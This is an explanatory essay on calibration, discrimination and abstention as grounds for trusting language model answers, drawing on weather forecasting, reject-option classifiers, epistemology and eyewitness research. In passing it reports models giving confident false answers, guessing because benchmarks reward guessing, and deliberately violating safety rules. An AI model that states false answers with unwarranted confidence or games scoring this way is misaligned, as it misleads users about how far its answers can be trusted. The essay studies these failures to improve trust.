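# Calibrated Confidence and Abstention as Grounds for Trusting AI Answers

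## Calibration, discrimination and abstention

Selective trust means believing a source's answers only when they come with a particular signal, such as high stated confidence. People routinely trust each other this way. A mechanic who often guesses wrong about gearboxes may still deserve belief when she says she is certain about the brakes. People can treat language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, the same way. A model may be wrong too often for people to believe everything it says, but still be right nearly every time it is confident.

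Whether that holds for a particular model depends on its record, which needs careful reading. A model's confidence can match its accuracy on average without helping anyone tell a right answer from a wrong one. Even when every confidence score is far too high, the scores can still separate right answers from wrong ones quite well. Forecasters and engineers developed measures of both properties decades before chatbots existed.

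### Why language models give false answers fluently

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, a large open-weight model, for first author Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates: 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. His real birthday is in autumn.

Their explanation starts with pretraining, when a model learns to imitate a huge body of text. Birthdays, unlike spelling, follow no pattern that a model can learn, so a model that has not absorbed a particular date can only produce a plausible one. For arbitrary facts like these, Kalai and colleagues prove that the error rate should be at least about the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training text. This bound applies to models whose probabilities match the statistics of the text, as pretraining tends to make them.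 If a fifth of birthdays appear only once, a freshly pretrained model should get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong. It will seldom get Einstein's wrong, because that date appears so often.

Later training could teach a model to admit ignorance. But most of the tests on which developers compete give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing never scores worse than abstaining. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026), which reviews this literature, takes the lower bound to suggest that better calibration alone cannot eliminate false answers. Abstention can eliminate them. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program with a database of questions and answers, a calculator, and "I don't know" for everything else would never hallucinate. It would also leave most questions unanswered, so the practical question is how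 many more questions a model must decline to answer to reduce its errors by a given amount.

### Calibration and the weather forecasters

A source is calibrated when its confidence matches its accuracy, so 80% of the answers it gives at 80% confidence are right. The idea developed in weather forecasting. In *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982), the statistician Dawid gave a definition that research on language models still uses. A forecaster is well calibrated if, in the long run, it rains on 30% of the days he gave a 30% chance of rain, and likewise for every other probability he gives. Such a forecaster's points fall on the diagonal of a plot of observed frequency against forecast probability. Dawid cites evidence that experienced weather forecasters were, on the whole, well calibrated. They had the advantage of finding out each day how the previous day's forecast had turned out.

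Calibration can be checked from a record of forecasts and outcomes, without assuming a "true" probability of rain in Denver on a given Tuesday. It therefore also applies to questions of fact, such as whether someone's birthday is 15 June, even though the answer is not a matter of chance. A source that says "70%" is calibrated if 70% of the answers with that label are right.

The usual summary for language models is the expected calibration error (ECE). An evaluator sorts the answers into groups of similar confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, weighting each group by its size:

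ECE = Σ (nₖ / N) × |accuracyₖ − confidenceₖ|

Here nₖ is the number of answers in group k and N is the total. A perfect ECE is zero. Suppose a model gives half its answers at 90% confidence and gets 70% of those right, and gives the other half at 60% confidence and gets 60% of those right. Its ECE is 0.10.

Uninformative forecasts can easily have a low ECE. Dawid noted that a forecaster who gives the long-run frequency of rain every day is calibrated, but that this does not make the forecasts good. If it rains on three days in ten, a forecast of 30% every morning is perfectly calibrated but does not help anyone decide which days to carry an umbrella.

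Dawid also considered a stricter test, which compares the average forecast with the frequency of rain on any set of days, provided that the decision to include a day does not depend on that day's weather. If rain tends to follow rain, the constant forecaster fails on the days after wet ones. The stricter test matters for selective trust because a model could be right on 95% of its confident answers overall, but right on nearly all of those about geography and far fewer of those about drug doses. A patient who relied on the overall figure would then place too much trust in the model's confident answers about doses.

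A forecaster is coherent if his probabilities obey the laws of probability, so that nobody can use them to construct a set of bets he is bound to lose. Dawid proved that a coherent forecaster who updates as he goes must be certain that he will pass all such calibration tests in the long run, however bad his record so far. Dawid saw this as a problem for the theory of coherence. It is also a reason to judge calibration by the forecaster's record and give little weight to his own expectations.

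### Two sources that are right equally often

Suppose two sources answer the same 100 questions and each gets 60 right. Source A states 60% confidence in every answer. Source B states 95% confidence in 40 answers, 38 of which are right, and about 37% in the other 60, 22 of which are right.

Both are calibrated, with an ECE of zero apart from rounding. A gives every answer 60% confidence and is right 60% of the time. B is right on 38 of the 40 answers it gives 95% confidence and on 22 of the 60 it gives 37%.

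A gives every answer the same label, so a person who wants only the dependable ones can't pick them out and must believe all the answers, including 40 errors, or none. With B, the same person can believe only the 40 confident answers, two of which are wrong. Unlike A, B has some discrimination, which is the degree to which confidence separates right answers from wrong ones.

The standard measure of discrimination is the AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". In plainer terms it is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with a tie counting as half. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect. B has 60 right answers and 40 wrong ones, which makes 2,400 pairs:

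- In 1,444 pairs (38 × 38) the right answer has 95% confidence and the wrong one 37%.
- In 912 pairs the two have equal confidence.
- In 44 pairs (22 × 2) the wrong answer has the higher confidence.

B's AUROC is therefore (1,444 + 456) / 2,400, or about 0.79. For A, every pair is a tie, so the AUROC is 0.5. AUROC depends only on the order of the answers, so B's would stay the same if its numbers were all too high but kept the same order.

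### The Brier score and its parts

The widely used Brier score reflects both calibration and discrimination. Brier (1950) proposed it in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* as a way to grade weather forecasts without tempting forecasters to misstate what they thought. People had argued for putting numbers on forecasts as early as 1906, but under the grading schemes of Brier's day a forecaster could do better by "playing the system". The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it does not), averaged over all the forecasts. Lower is better, and a forecaster can expect the best score by giving an honest probability, which also makes the score attractive for training models. The original version adds the squares for rain and for no rain, so it runs from 0 to 2. The version in common use today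 counts only one of them and runs from 0 to 1.

For A, each of the 60 right answers contributes (1 − 0.6)² = 0.16 and each of the 40 wrong ones contributes 0.6² = 0.36, which averages to 0.24. For B the sum is

(38 × 0.05² + 2 × 0.95² + 22 × 0.63² + 38 × 0.37²) / 100 ≈ 0.16

Murphy showed in 1973 where such a difference comes from. Siegert, in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition*, gives the formulas, which in words come to this:

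Brier score = miscalibration − resolution + uncertainty

Miscalibration is the average squared gap between the confidence in each group and the share of right answers in that group. (Meteorologists call this term "reliability", although zero is the best value.) Resolution is the average squared gap between the share of right answers in each group and the share overall. It is higher when those shares differ more between groups, so it measures discrimination. Uncertainty is the overall share right multiplied by the overall share wrong, which is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 for both sources. A has no miscalibration and no resolution, so it scores 0.24. B also has no miscalibration, but its resolution is 0.4 × (0.95 − 0.60)² + 0.6 × (0.37 − 0.60)², or about 0.08, which accounts for all of its advantage over A.

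An overconfident copy of B would give the same answers in the same two groups, but with confidence of 99% and 80% instead of 95% and 37%.

| | Source A | Source B | Overconfident copy of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers out of 100 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| ECE | 0 | 0 | 0.28 |
| AUROC | 0.50 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Miscalibration | 0 | 0 | 0.11 |
| Resolution | 0 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Brier score | 0.24 | 0.16 | 0.27 |

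The overconfident copy has the worst Brier score, worse even than A's. Yet anyone with its record can use it as they would use B, by believing the 99% answers and ignoring the rest. The meteorologists Zhu and Ebert write that a statistical correction can in principle always repair calibration after the fact but can't improve resolution. Here the correction is to read "80%" as 37%. No correction can turn A into B, because A's labels contain no information to recover.

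Brier reported a real series of 85 rain forecasts that were overconfident but showed some discrimination. It rained only half the time when the forecaster put the chance at 80% or more, and 7% of the time when the forecaster put it below 20%. The forecasts were therefore informative, though the forecaster needed to adjust the probability scale. Brier also recognized that matching the observed frequencies is not enough to make forecasts useful, and that the most useful forecasts are generally those near 0% or 100%.

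So discrimination matters more than calibration to someone who has a record to work from. Someone who sees only a single answer marked "80%" has to take the number at face value, so calibration matters just as much to them.

When a source forecasts whether its own answers are right, the uncertainty term in the Brier score depends on how often the source is right, so a low score may just mean that the questions were easy. A source that gets 95 of 100 questions right and gives 95% confidence every time scores under 0.05, far better than B, even though it has no discrimination.

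### Coverage, selective accuracy and the option to reject

Coverage is the share of questions that a source answers, or whose answers a reader accepts. Selective accuracy is the share of right answers among those. Raising the confidence threshold lowers coverage and, if the source discriminates, raises selective accuracy. For B the exchange looks like this, with averages wherever the reader picks answers at random:

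| Answers from B that the reader accepts | Coverage | Selective accuracy | Errors accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half of the 95% answers | 20% | 95% | 1 |
| All 40 of the 95% answers | 40% | 95% | 2 |
| Those 40 and a third of the 37% answers | 60% | 76% | 15 |
| Those 40 and two thirds of the 37% answers | 80% | 66% | 27 |
| Everything | 100% | 60% | 40 |

Cutting coverage below 40% discards right answers without raising average selective accuracy, because B's confidence doesn't distinguish the two wrong confident answers from the right ones. With A, selective accuracy averages 60% at every level of coverage.

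Engineers met this trade-off in pattern recognition, for instance in machines that read printed characters. A machine that has to label every smudged character will mislabel some, but a machine with a reject option can set the doubtful ones aside. Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, worked out the best rule for rejecting and the general relation between error and rejection rates. As Hellman and Raviv (1970) state the rule in *Probability of Error, Equivocation, and the Chernoff Bound*, the machine finds the most probable label and rejects the case if that label's probability is below a threshold. The threshold depends on how bad an error is compared with a rejection.

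Suppose a wrong answer does harm E, a rejection does harm R and a right answer does none. Answering at confidence p then does an average harm of (1 − p) × E, which is less than R when p is above 1 − R/E. If a wrong answer does ten times the harm of a rejection, the threshold is 90%, and a user of B should take the 40 confident answers and leave the rest. If it does one and a half times the harm, the threshold is 33% and even B's weak answers are worth having. Beyond twenty times the harm, the threshold passes 95% and the user should ignore B altogether.

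Chow's rule assumes that the probabilities are correct. *Multiple Reject Thresholds*, which tests the rule on remote-sensing images, shows that it no longer gives the best trade-off when the probabilities contain errors. For example, if a wrong answer does four times the harm of abstaining, the threshold is 75%, and all 60 of the "80%" answers from the overconfident copy of B pass, though barely a third are right.

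Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, avoid the problem by using confidence only to rank answers. Given a trained image classifier, a target error rate and a sample of labelled images, their procedure sorts the images by confidence and searches for a threshold that keeps a statistical bound on the error rate below the target and coverage as high as it can. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, the procedure guaranteed an error rate below 1% at more than 78% coverage, using a network with about 93.5% accuracy on all images. On the much harder ImageNet, it guaranteed a 2% error rate at almost 60% coverage, counting an answer as right if the true label was among the network's top five. Each guarantee holds with 99.9% probability, assuming that new images come from the same distribution as the sample.

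In the same experiments, the error rate depended heavily on the choice of confidence signal. Geifman and El-Yaniv compared two signals at 60% coverage on ImageNet's stricter task, where only the top label counts. Ranking answers by the network's highest output probability gave a 10% error rate, while ranking them by how steady the output stayed when parts of the network dropped out at random gave more than 20%. A poor result for selective trust may therefore come from a poor signal, and a better signal may exist.

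*Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024) distinguishes two ways to manage the trade-off between errors and coverage, the share of questions a system answers. A user can cap the error rate and have the system answer as many questions as possible, or fix the coverage and have it make as few errors as possible. A clinic might cap the error rate, while a help desk with staff for only one call in five has to fix coverage at 80% and accept the resulting error rate.

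*Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two reasons to reject a case, ambiguity and novelty. An ambiguous case lies in a region where the model cannot recover the right answer, perhaps because the input omits relevant information, and more training data may not help. A novel case is unlike anything in the training data. Novelty is the harder problem for selective trust, because a confidence threshold that works on familiar questions gives no protection on unfamiliar ones unless the model's confidence also drops on them.

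### An abstention, a number and a hedge

A language model can signal doubt by abstaining, giving a numerical confidence level, or hedging in words. Each needs its own test, since a model may do well at one and badly at another.

An abstention is a reply such as "I don't know", and it differs from a refusal on policy grounds. A model that declines to explain how to make a nerve agent may well have the answer, so its refusal is not evidence that it doesn't know. In the terms of Hendrickx and colleagues, a model that abstains has an integrated rejector, because the same system produces the answers and decides when to withhold them. Training sets the threshold for abstaining, and the reader cannot change it. If B said "I don't know" whenever its confidence fell below 50%, a cautious reader would lose nothing, but a quiz player who faces no penalty for guessing would lose 22 right answers. Coverage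 and selective accuracy are the natural measures of a model that abstains, because computing an AUROC requires confidence values for the withheld answers too.

A numerical confidence lets readers set their own threshold, such as 95% for a medical question or 40% for a quiz. Stated confidence is what the model expresses in its answer, as in "I am 85% sure". An internal confidence signal is a measure that someone computes from the model's probabilities, from repeated samples of its answers, or from its activations, the values that pass through the network as it runs. Stated and internal confidence can disagree. In the birthday test by Kalai and colleagues, the model gave three replies, each a date with no sign of doubt, and its uncertainty showed only in the disagreement among them. Someone who asked once would have seen a confident error, a wrong answer given with high confidence, which selective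 trust does not filter out.

A hedge is a phrase that weakens a claim, such as "I think" or "probably". To compute an ECE for hedges, an evaluator has to decide what probability each one stands for, and readers may decide differently. Hedging is also different from giving a vaguer answer. Kalai and colleagues contrast "September 30" with "Sometime in autumn" as replies to a question about a date. Adding "probably" to the first reply weakens the commitment but keeps the exact date, while a source that knows the season can give the second reply without a hedge.

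## The case for trusting a source only when it is confident

Source B in the example above is wrong too often for anyone to believe everything it says, but someone who believes only its confident answers will seldom go wrong. Whether she is also justified in believing them is a question for epistemology, the branch of philosophy that deals with knowledge and belief. The strongest argument that she is goes like this:

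1. A belief is justified if it comes from a reliable process, and the believer has no evidence at hand that should have stopped her.
2. "Accept what this source says when it marks the answer as confident" is a process that a person can use.
3. That process can be reliable where "accept whatever this source says" is not.
4. So a person can be justified in believing a source's confident answers even if she would not be justified in believing all its answers.

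Premise 3 is a matter of arithmetic, since with source B the restricted process is right 95% of the time and the unrestricted one 60%. The dispute is over whether reliability is enough for justification, and whether the restricted process is a real process or just a convenient way of dividing the record.

### Reliable processes

Goldman (1979) argued in *What Is Justified Belief?* that a belief's justification depends on the reliability of the process that causes it, a view now called process reliabilism. His reason was that bad ways of forming beliefs, such as wishful thinking, guesswork and hasty generalization, all tend to produce errors, while perception, memory and good reasoning mostly produce truths. A reliable process can still fail, so a justified belief can be false. The believer also doesn't have to be able to defend the belief. Someone who learned a fact from good evidence but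 has forgotten the evidence may still be justified in believing it.

Goldman uses "process" to mean a general procedure that turns inputs into beliefs. The procedure has to be general because a single instance of forming a belief has no success rate.

Some of Goldman's examples already look like selective trust. A person who glimpses a mountain goat from far away is less justified in believing she saw one than a person who had a good look from 30 yards. A belief based on a hazy memory is less justified than one based on a distinct memory. Goldman grades these beliefs by the quality of the impression, rather than by the average reliability of all vision or all memory. The believer can notice that quality, and a listener could use a source's confidence in the same way.

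The clause in premise 1 about contrary evidence comes from another of Goldman's cases. Jones remembers being seven. His parents, whom he has every reason to trust, tell him falsely that he had amnesia at that age and that his memories of it are fake. Jones keeps believing his memories. They are genuine, so the process is reliable, but Goldman thinks the beliefs are unjustified because Jones ignored evidence he should have used. He therefore adds the condition that the believer must have no other reliable process available that would have led him to give up the belief. Goldman has in mind processes such as recalling evidence one already has and thinking through what it implies, since requiring people to always look for more evidence would be too demanding.

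He does not require Jones to have evidence that memory works. Many philosophers are stricter about trusting what other people say, and DuVall (2026) argues in *The Epistemic Limits of Language Models* that automatic trust in a language model is unjustified on the leading accounts of testimony.

### Degrees of belief

A listener can also believe an answer to a degree, which philosophers call a credence and measure on a scale from 0 to 1. Goldman's theory, which judges a process by the share of its beliefs that are true, doesn't apply directly to credences, because a credence of 0.7 is neither true nor false.

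Dunn, in *Reliability for Degrees of Belief*, proposes that a process for forming credences is reliable to the extent that it is calibrated. He uses an example about birds to argue against the obvious alternative, the Brier score. One process detects a red patch in a tree and gives a credence of 0.7 that a cardinal is there, and a cardinal is there 70% of the time. Another detects a blue patch and gives a credence of 0.6 that a blue jay is there, but one is there 95% of the time. The blue jay process has the better (lower) Brier score, 0.17 against 0.21, even though its credences are far too low and the cardinal process gives the best credence it could, given what it detects.

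On this view sources A and B are equally reliable, since both are calibrated. Dunn accepts such results. He compares two calibrated ways of diagnosing broken fingers, one based only on swelling and the other on both swelling and pain. A doctor would prefer the second, and Dunn agrees that it is better, but he attributes this to a separate virtue, which the resolution term of the Brier score measures.

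In *Reliability Theories of Justified Credence*, Tang thinks calibration is too weak a requirement for justification. A forecaster who each morning gives the long-run frequency of rain as her forecast is calibrated, but if she ignores strong evidence of rain, her credence is unjustified. Tang's own account requires a justified credence to match the probability that the proposition is true given the grounds on which the person bases her credence, and to still match given any fuller grounds she has.

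Suppose a listener knows that B is right 60% of the time and, ignoring B's confidence, gives each of its answers a credence of 0.6. She is calibrated, but her credence fails Tang's second condition every time. She has heard how confident B was, and given that evidence, the probability that an answer is right is either 95% or about 37%.

Pettigrew (2018), in *What is justified credence?*, would judge her less harshly. In his example, someone draws a ball from an urn in which half the balls are white. She sees that it is white and has the number 73 on it, but she bases her credence on the number alone and so gives 0.5 to its being white. Her credence has one kind of justification, because it fits the grounds she used, but lacks another, because it does not fit all the grounds she had. The listener who gives every answer 0.6 also has only the first kind. Pettigrew shows that Dunn's and Tang's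 accounts of this first kind are equivalent if one identifies a process by the grounds it works from.

He complains that neither of them explains why anyone should want calibrated credences. His answer is accuracy: given a person's grounds, the credence that matches the probability is also the one with the best expected accuracy. The same reasoning gives a threshold for outright belief. Let a true belief be worth R, a false one cost W, and suspending judgment be worth nothing. Believing a proposition with probability p is then worth pR − (1 − p)W on average, which is above zero when

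p > W / (R + W)

This has the same form as Chow's rule for rejecting doubtful characters. With source B, the restricted process passes whenever W is less than 19 times R, while the unrestricted one passes only when W is less than 1.5 times R. When W is between 1.5 and 19 times R, only selective trust is justified.

In all three accounts, the listener's credence has to fit. B's overconfident copy is badly miscalibrated, but a listener who knows its record and corrects its numbers still has justified credences, while one who takes the numbers at face value does not.

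### Eyewitnesses

Criminal courts have long had to deal with eyewitnesses, who are often wrong and sometimes very sure. *The Relationship Between Eyewitness Confidence and Identification Accuracy* (Wixted and Wells, 2017) reports that DNA tests had overturned 349 wrongful convictions in the United States since 1989, and that mistaken eyewitnesses played a part in over 70% of them. In every such case that the legal scholar Brandon Garrett examined, the witness was highly confident at trial. Courts in several states have responded by telling juries to give little or no weight to a witness's confidence.

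Wixted and Wells think this is a mistake, because most of those witnesses had been unsure at the start. Jennifer Thompson looked at police photographs for nearly five minutes before she picked out Ronald Cotton, saying "I think this is the guy". She became certain after the police encouraged her, and she testified confidently against him in 1985. Cotton spent more than ten years in prison for a rape he did not commit. Years later Thompson remembered being completely confident from the beginning.

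Their claim is that a witness's confidence is a good guide to accuracy the first time anyone tests her memory, provided that the police meet five conditions:

- The lineup has only one suspect. The others, called fillers, are people the police know to be innocent, and there are usually at least five of them.
- The suspect does not stand out from the fillers.
- The police warn the witness that the offender may not be in the lineup.
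- The officer running the lineup does not know which person is the suspect.
- The witness states her confidence at the moment she makes the identification.

The last two matter because confidence is easy to inflate. A remark such as "Good, you identified the suspect" raises witnesses' confidence in mistaken identifications by about one standard deviation. It has less effect on their confidence in correct ones, so confidence becomes a worse guide to whether an identification is correct.

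Wixted and Mickes (2025), in *Suspect identification accuracy from lineups, in the lab and in the field*, report results from a laboratory study of 6,230 people by Ayala and colleagues and from 348 Houston police lineups. In both, about 97% of suspects identified with high confidence were guilty, assuming that half of all lineups contain the culprit. The Houston figure is an estimate from a statistical model because nobody knows for certain which of those suspects were guilty.

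The 97% leaves out a lot of errors, however. A witness who picks a filler has made a mistake, but the police know it immediately and nobody goes to prison, so the figure covers only picks of suspects. The laboratory counts make it possible to put the fillers back in:

| Witness's confidence | All picks | Share right | Picks of a suspect | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1,676 | 35% | 709 | 83% |
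| Medium | 986 | 56% | 602 | 92% |
| High | 1,148 | 81% | 956 | 98% |
| Any | 3,810 | 55% | 2,267 | 92% |

(The number of innocent suspects is an estimate, and the 98% falls to 97% after adjustment for the share of lineups with the culprit.)

Witnesses who picked somebody were right 55% of the time, and the highly confident ones were right 81% of the time. The further rise to 97% comes from the fillers, which let the police discard many of the errors that confidence misses. Someone reading a chatbot's answers usually has no such check, so 81% is the better comparison for trusting only confident answers. That is still a large improvement on 55%, but it may not be enough where mistakes are serious.

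The witnesses also seem to have known when their view was poor. A third of those who saw the culprit from a simulated 10 feet went on to pick a suspect with high confidence. At 210 feet fewer than 3% did, and 89% of those picks were right. But in a similar experiment by Lockamyeir and colleagues, only 19 of 1,194 people who had seen the culprit from 20 metres picked a suspect with high confidence, and 63% of them were right. Wixted and Mickes emphasize how rare such picks are. Their rarity is reassuring about the system as a whole, but it doesn't help a jury hearing from one of those 19 witnesses. Later research on the 2017 claim has had mixed results, according to *Using live-action 360-degree video to assess the impact of exposure duration*.

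The precedent shows that selective trust can work with a source that is often wrong, but it can't establish that this holds for a language model, because the model's confidence has quite different causes.

### Who does the filtering

A witness who declines to pick anyone has done the filtering herself. Thompson's "I think" left it to the police.

The same goes for B. Suppose it replies "I don't know" to the 60 questions on which it has low confidence. A credulous listener, who believes everything B asserts, ends up with 40 beliefs, two of them false. If B instead answers those 60 questions but starts each answer with "I'm not sure, but", the credulous listener ends up with 100 beliefs, 40 of them false. A listener who believes only the unhedged answers has the same 40 beliefs in both cases.

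When a source abstains if it is unsure, accepting whatever it says is a reliable process, and the listener doesn't need to be careful. But she depends on the source continuing to abstain. Goldman, with some hesitation, counts only what happens inside the believer's head as part of the process, so B's abstaining improves the answers that reach her but is not her achievement. If B's developer released a version that guessed where the old one had abstained, her beliefs would go from 95% right to 60% right, even though she formed them in the same way.

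The listener has to withhold belief when the source hedges. Suppose two people hear B give a confident, correct answer, and both believe it. The first would have withheld belief if B had hedged, but the second would have believed the answer anyway. They have the same evidence, but only the first is using the reliable process. The second is using the process of accepting whatever B says, which is right 60% of the time, and this happens to be one of the correct answers. So on Goldman's theory the second person's belief is unjustified unless 60% is reliable enough. When she believes a hedged answer, she is like Jones, who ignored a warning.

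Hedges can also get lost. A listener may remember the answer and forget the "probably", or repeat the answer to a colleague without it, much as Thompson's doubt had disappeared by the time she testified. An abstention avoids this problem because it contains no answer to repeat. The case for hedging as a protection against error depends on how often readers respond to hedges, which is an empirical question.

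### Is the restricted process gerrymandered?

For any record of right and wrong answers, someone can write a rule that selects only the right ones. "Accept what the source says on questions 3, 8 and 11" may have a perfect record, and "accept what the source says when it is true" always does. Goldman pointed out in 1979 that a process described narrowly enough has only one instance, so it is either completely reliable or completely unreliable. Philosophers call the problem of choosing the right description the generality problem. A critic can say that "accept the confident answers" is another rule chosen to make the source look reliable, and that the real process is "accept what this source says", which is right 60% of the time.

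The natural reply is that a listener can see an answer's stated confidence, and act on it, before she knows whether the answer is right. Unlike "accept the true answers", "accept the answers marked 95%" is a rule anyone can follow, and following it affects what a person believes.

Tang takes a similar approach, borrowed from the philosopher William Alston, in which the features a person responds to determine which process she is using. In Tang's example, Ida hears her biology teacher say in a low-pitched voice that Darwin was born in 1809, and she gives the claim a credence of 0.9. If she would have reacted the same way to a high-pitched voice, pitch is not part of her process. If she would have trusted her father less, the fact that the speaker is her teacher is part of it. By that test, confidence is part of the careful listener's process but not the credulous listener's.

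This answers the charge that the process is an invention, but another objection remains. Goldman himself suggested that only processes that accept inputs with any content should count. He wanted to exclude "believe whatever the Pope asserts". That rule would be perfectly reliable if the Pope were infallible, but Goldman thought it would not justify anyone's beliefs. "Believe whatever B asserts with confidence" looks like the same kind of rule. A defender of selective trust can reject Goldman's suggestion, as Tang in effect does with Ida, or say that the listener is using a broader process, such as learning from experience which signs go with accuracy. The broader process is harder to object to, but it requires the listener to have some experience of the source.

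Seeing a mark and acting on it is also not enough to make the process reliable. Dunn describes a crazy professor who lies to every odd-numbered student who asks him a question that day and tells the truth to every even-numbered one. If Jane can see her place in the queue and believes the professor only when it is even, her record will be perfect. But Dunn treats it as an accident that the even-numbered students get the truth, since the professor could as easily have done the reverse. Dunn judges reliability by nearby possible cases as well as actual ones, and in many of the possible cases Jane's rule would give her only lies. A source's confidence is a better mark than a place in the queue only if something about the source makes it more confident when it is right.

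The reply also doesn't tell a listener how finely to divide the answers. Consider again the patient whose source is less accurate about drug doses than its overall record suggests. If she responds only to confidence, she is using a process that is 95% reliable overall, so her belief about a dose comes from a reliable process by Alston's test. The belief is still unjustified under Tang's condition about fuller grounds, because she knows that the question was about a dose. Tang seems right about the patient, but she could notice many other features of a question, such as its length, its language and how obscure the drug is. If all of them count, the groups soon become too small to have a record. Tang acknowledges that he has no full solution to this generality problem. In practice, a listener has to settle for groups of answers that are large enough to test and similar enough for the result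 to be informative.

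## The case for hedged answers over silence

A person who believes only source B's confident answers loses the 22 right answers among the other 60. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, argue that with language models this kind of loss is too large to accept. When a model's answer is uncertain, they want the model to give it anyway and express the uncertainty. Their argument covers short factual questions with one clear answer, given to a model without a search engine or other tools. They focus mainly on obscure facts, such as which US station first showed the Canadian reality series *To Serve and Protect*.

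### What silence costs

Models have become more accurate on such questions, but Yona and colleagues think this is mostly because the models have absorbed more facts. They see much less progress in distinguishing the facts a model has absorbed from those it hasn't. They conjecture that models may not be able to tell right answers from wrong ones well enough to remove their errors without also removing many correct answers. A developer who wants no false answers must then make the model abstain whenever it is in doubt. Yona and colleagues call the correct answers lost this way a "utility tax".

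To estimate the tax, Yona and colleagues simulated 25,000 answers, a quarter of them wrong, and gave each a random confidence score. Right answers tended to score higher than wrong ones, but the two sets of scores overlapped widely, as they do in real models. They then adjusted the scores until calibration was almost perfect, so that any remaining problem would come from weak discrimination. Finally, they raised the confidence threshold step by step and counted the right and wrong answers above it.

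The AUROC was 0.71. At that level, cutting the error rate from 25% to 5% discards 52% of the right answers. At 0.85 the loss is still about 28%, and it falls below 5% only from 0.95. The published values that Yona and colleagues reviewed for factual questions mostly lie between 0.70 and 0.85. For 100 questions, their figures work out as follows:

| | Right answers lost | Right answers given | Wrong answers given | Selective accuracy |
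|---|---|---|---|---|
| No abstention | none | 75 | 25 | 75% |
| AUROC 0.71 | 52% | 36 | 5 | 88% |
| AUROC 0.85 | about 28% | 54 | 5 | about 92% |
| AUROC 0.95 | under 5% | over 71 | 5 | over 93% |

The 5% target is a share of all questions, including those the model leaves unanswered. At an AUROC of 0.71, the model answers 41 of the 100 questions, and about 12% of those answers are wrong. A reader who wanted to be wrong on only 5% of the answers she believed would have to give up about 97% of the right answers, given the same distributions of scores.

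That result, which looks very bad for selective trust, depends on the shape of the distributions as well as on the AUROC. Source B has an AUROC of 0.79, which is within the range that Yona and colleagues found. Yet someone who believes only its 40 confident answers loses just 37% of B's right answers and is right 95% of the time. Nearly all of B's errors have low confidence, while the simulated errors continue almost to the top of the scale. Yona and colleagues recognize that an AUROC can hide such differences, and they ask researchers to plot the whole curve of right answers against errors.

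Other evidence also supports the conjecture. Probes, small classifiers trained on a model's activations to detect false statements, often fail on new kinds of questions. Training that got models to confess to deliberate violations of safety rules did not get them to report hallucinations. On SimpleQA Verified, a test of factual knowledge, most leading models rarely abstained and made many errors, while the more cautious ones abstained on many questions they could have answered correctly. However, some newer models combine wide knowledge with few wrong answers, which counts against a strict reading of the conjecture.

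Kalai and colleagues argue instead that models guess because tests reward guessing. Both diagnoses could be correct. Better scoring would make developers more willing to let a model abstain, but it would not reduce the number of right answers lost for each error avoided.

### Hallucination as confident error

People often call any false statement from a model a hallucination. Yona, Geva and Matias reserve the word for confident errors, meaning false information that the model gives without suitable qualification. A model tested in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?* (Yona, Aharoni and Geva, 2024) stated flatly that Harold Pinter wrote the film *The Dress*. Alex van Warmerdam wrote it, so the answer is a hallucination under either definition. "I'm not sure, but it might have been Harold Pinter" would be a hallucination only under the usual definition.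 Yona, Geva and Matias would call it a hypothesis for the reader to consider.

They illustrate the benefit of hedging with 100 answers, each given with 60% confidence, of which 60 are right. If the model abstains, it withholds the 60 right answers. If it answers without hedging, it produces 40 hallucinations. If it hedges, the reader gets the 60 right answers, and the 40 wrong ones come with a warning.

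Defining hallucinations to exclude hedged errors does not by itself make any answer more accurate. A developer could reduce the count of hallucinations to zero by putting "I think" in front of every answer. Yona and colleagues reject this because a hedge on every answer carries no information. They want hedges to vary with the model's own confidence in each answer, which they call faithful uncertainty.

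### Matching the model's internal state

The definition comes from the 2024 paper and compares two numbers. The first is internal confidence. An evaluator puts the same question to the model again, say 20 times, and takes the share of the new answers that do not contradict the original. The second is decisiveness, the probability that a reader would give the claim if she went only by the wording. In practice, another language model estimates it. For a response that makes several claims,

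faithfulness = 1 − average of |decisiveness − internal confidence|

Suppose 8 of the 20 new answers contradict the first, so internal confidence is 0.6. Stating the first answer without a hedge has a decisiveness of about 1 and scores 0.6 for faithfulness. If readers take "probably" to mean 70%, adding that word raises the score to 0.9. Hedging an answer that the model repeats every time lowers the score, so the measure penalizes needless caution as well as overconfidence. In the birthday test described earlier, each of the model's three dates contradicted the other two, so a faithful reply would have expressed almost no confidence in any of them.

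This formula does not take into account whether the answer is true. Yona, Aharoni and Geva give the example of a model that has learned from conspiracy channels and repeats the same false claim every time it is asked. A calibrated model would hedge the claim heavily, because claims of that kind are usually false. A faithful model would state it flatly, which the researchers prefer because a hedge would misrepresent the model's internal state.

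The same feature supports the argument that faithful uncertainty is achievable in principle. A model can't eliminate errors without information about the world that it may not have, but to be faithful, its output only has to match its internal confidence. If that confidence is 0.6, training has to connect that value to suitable words, whether or not 60% of such answers are true. Developers can also measure internal confidence by sampling, without checking any facts.

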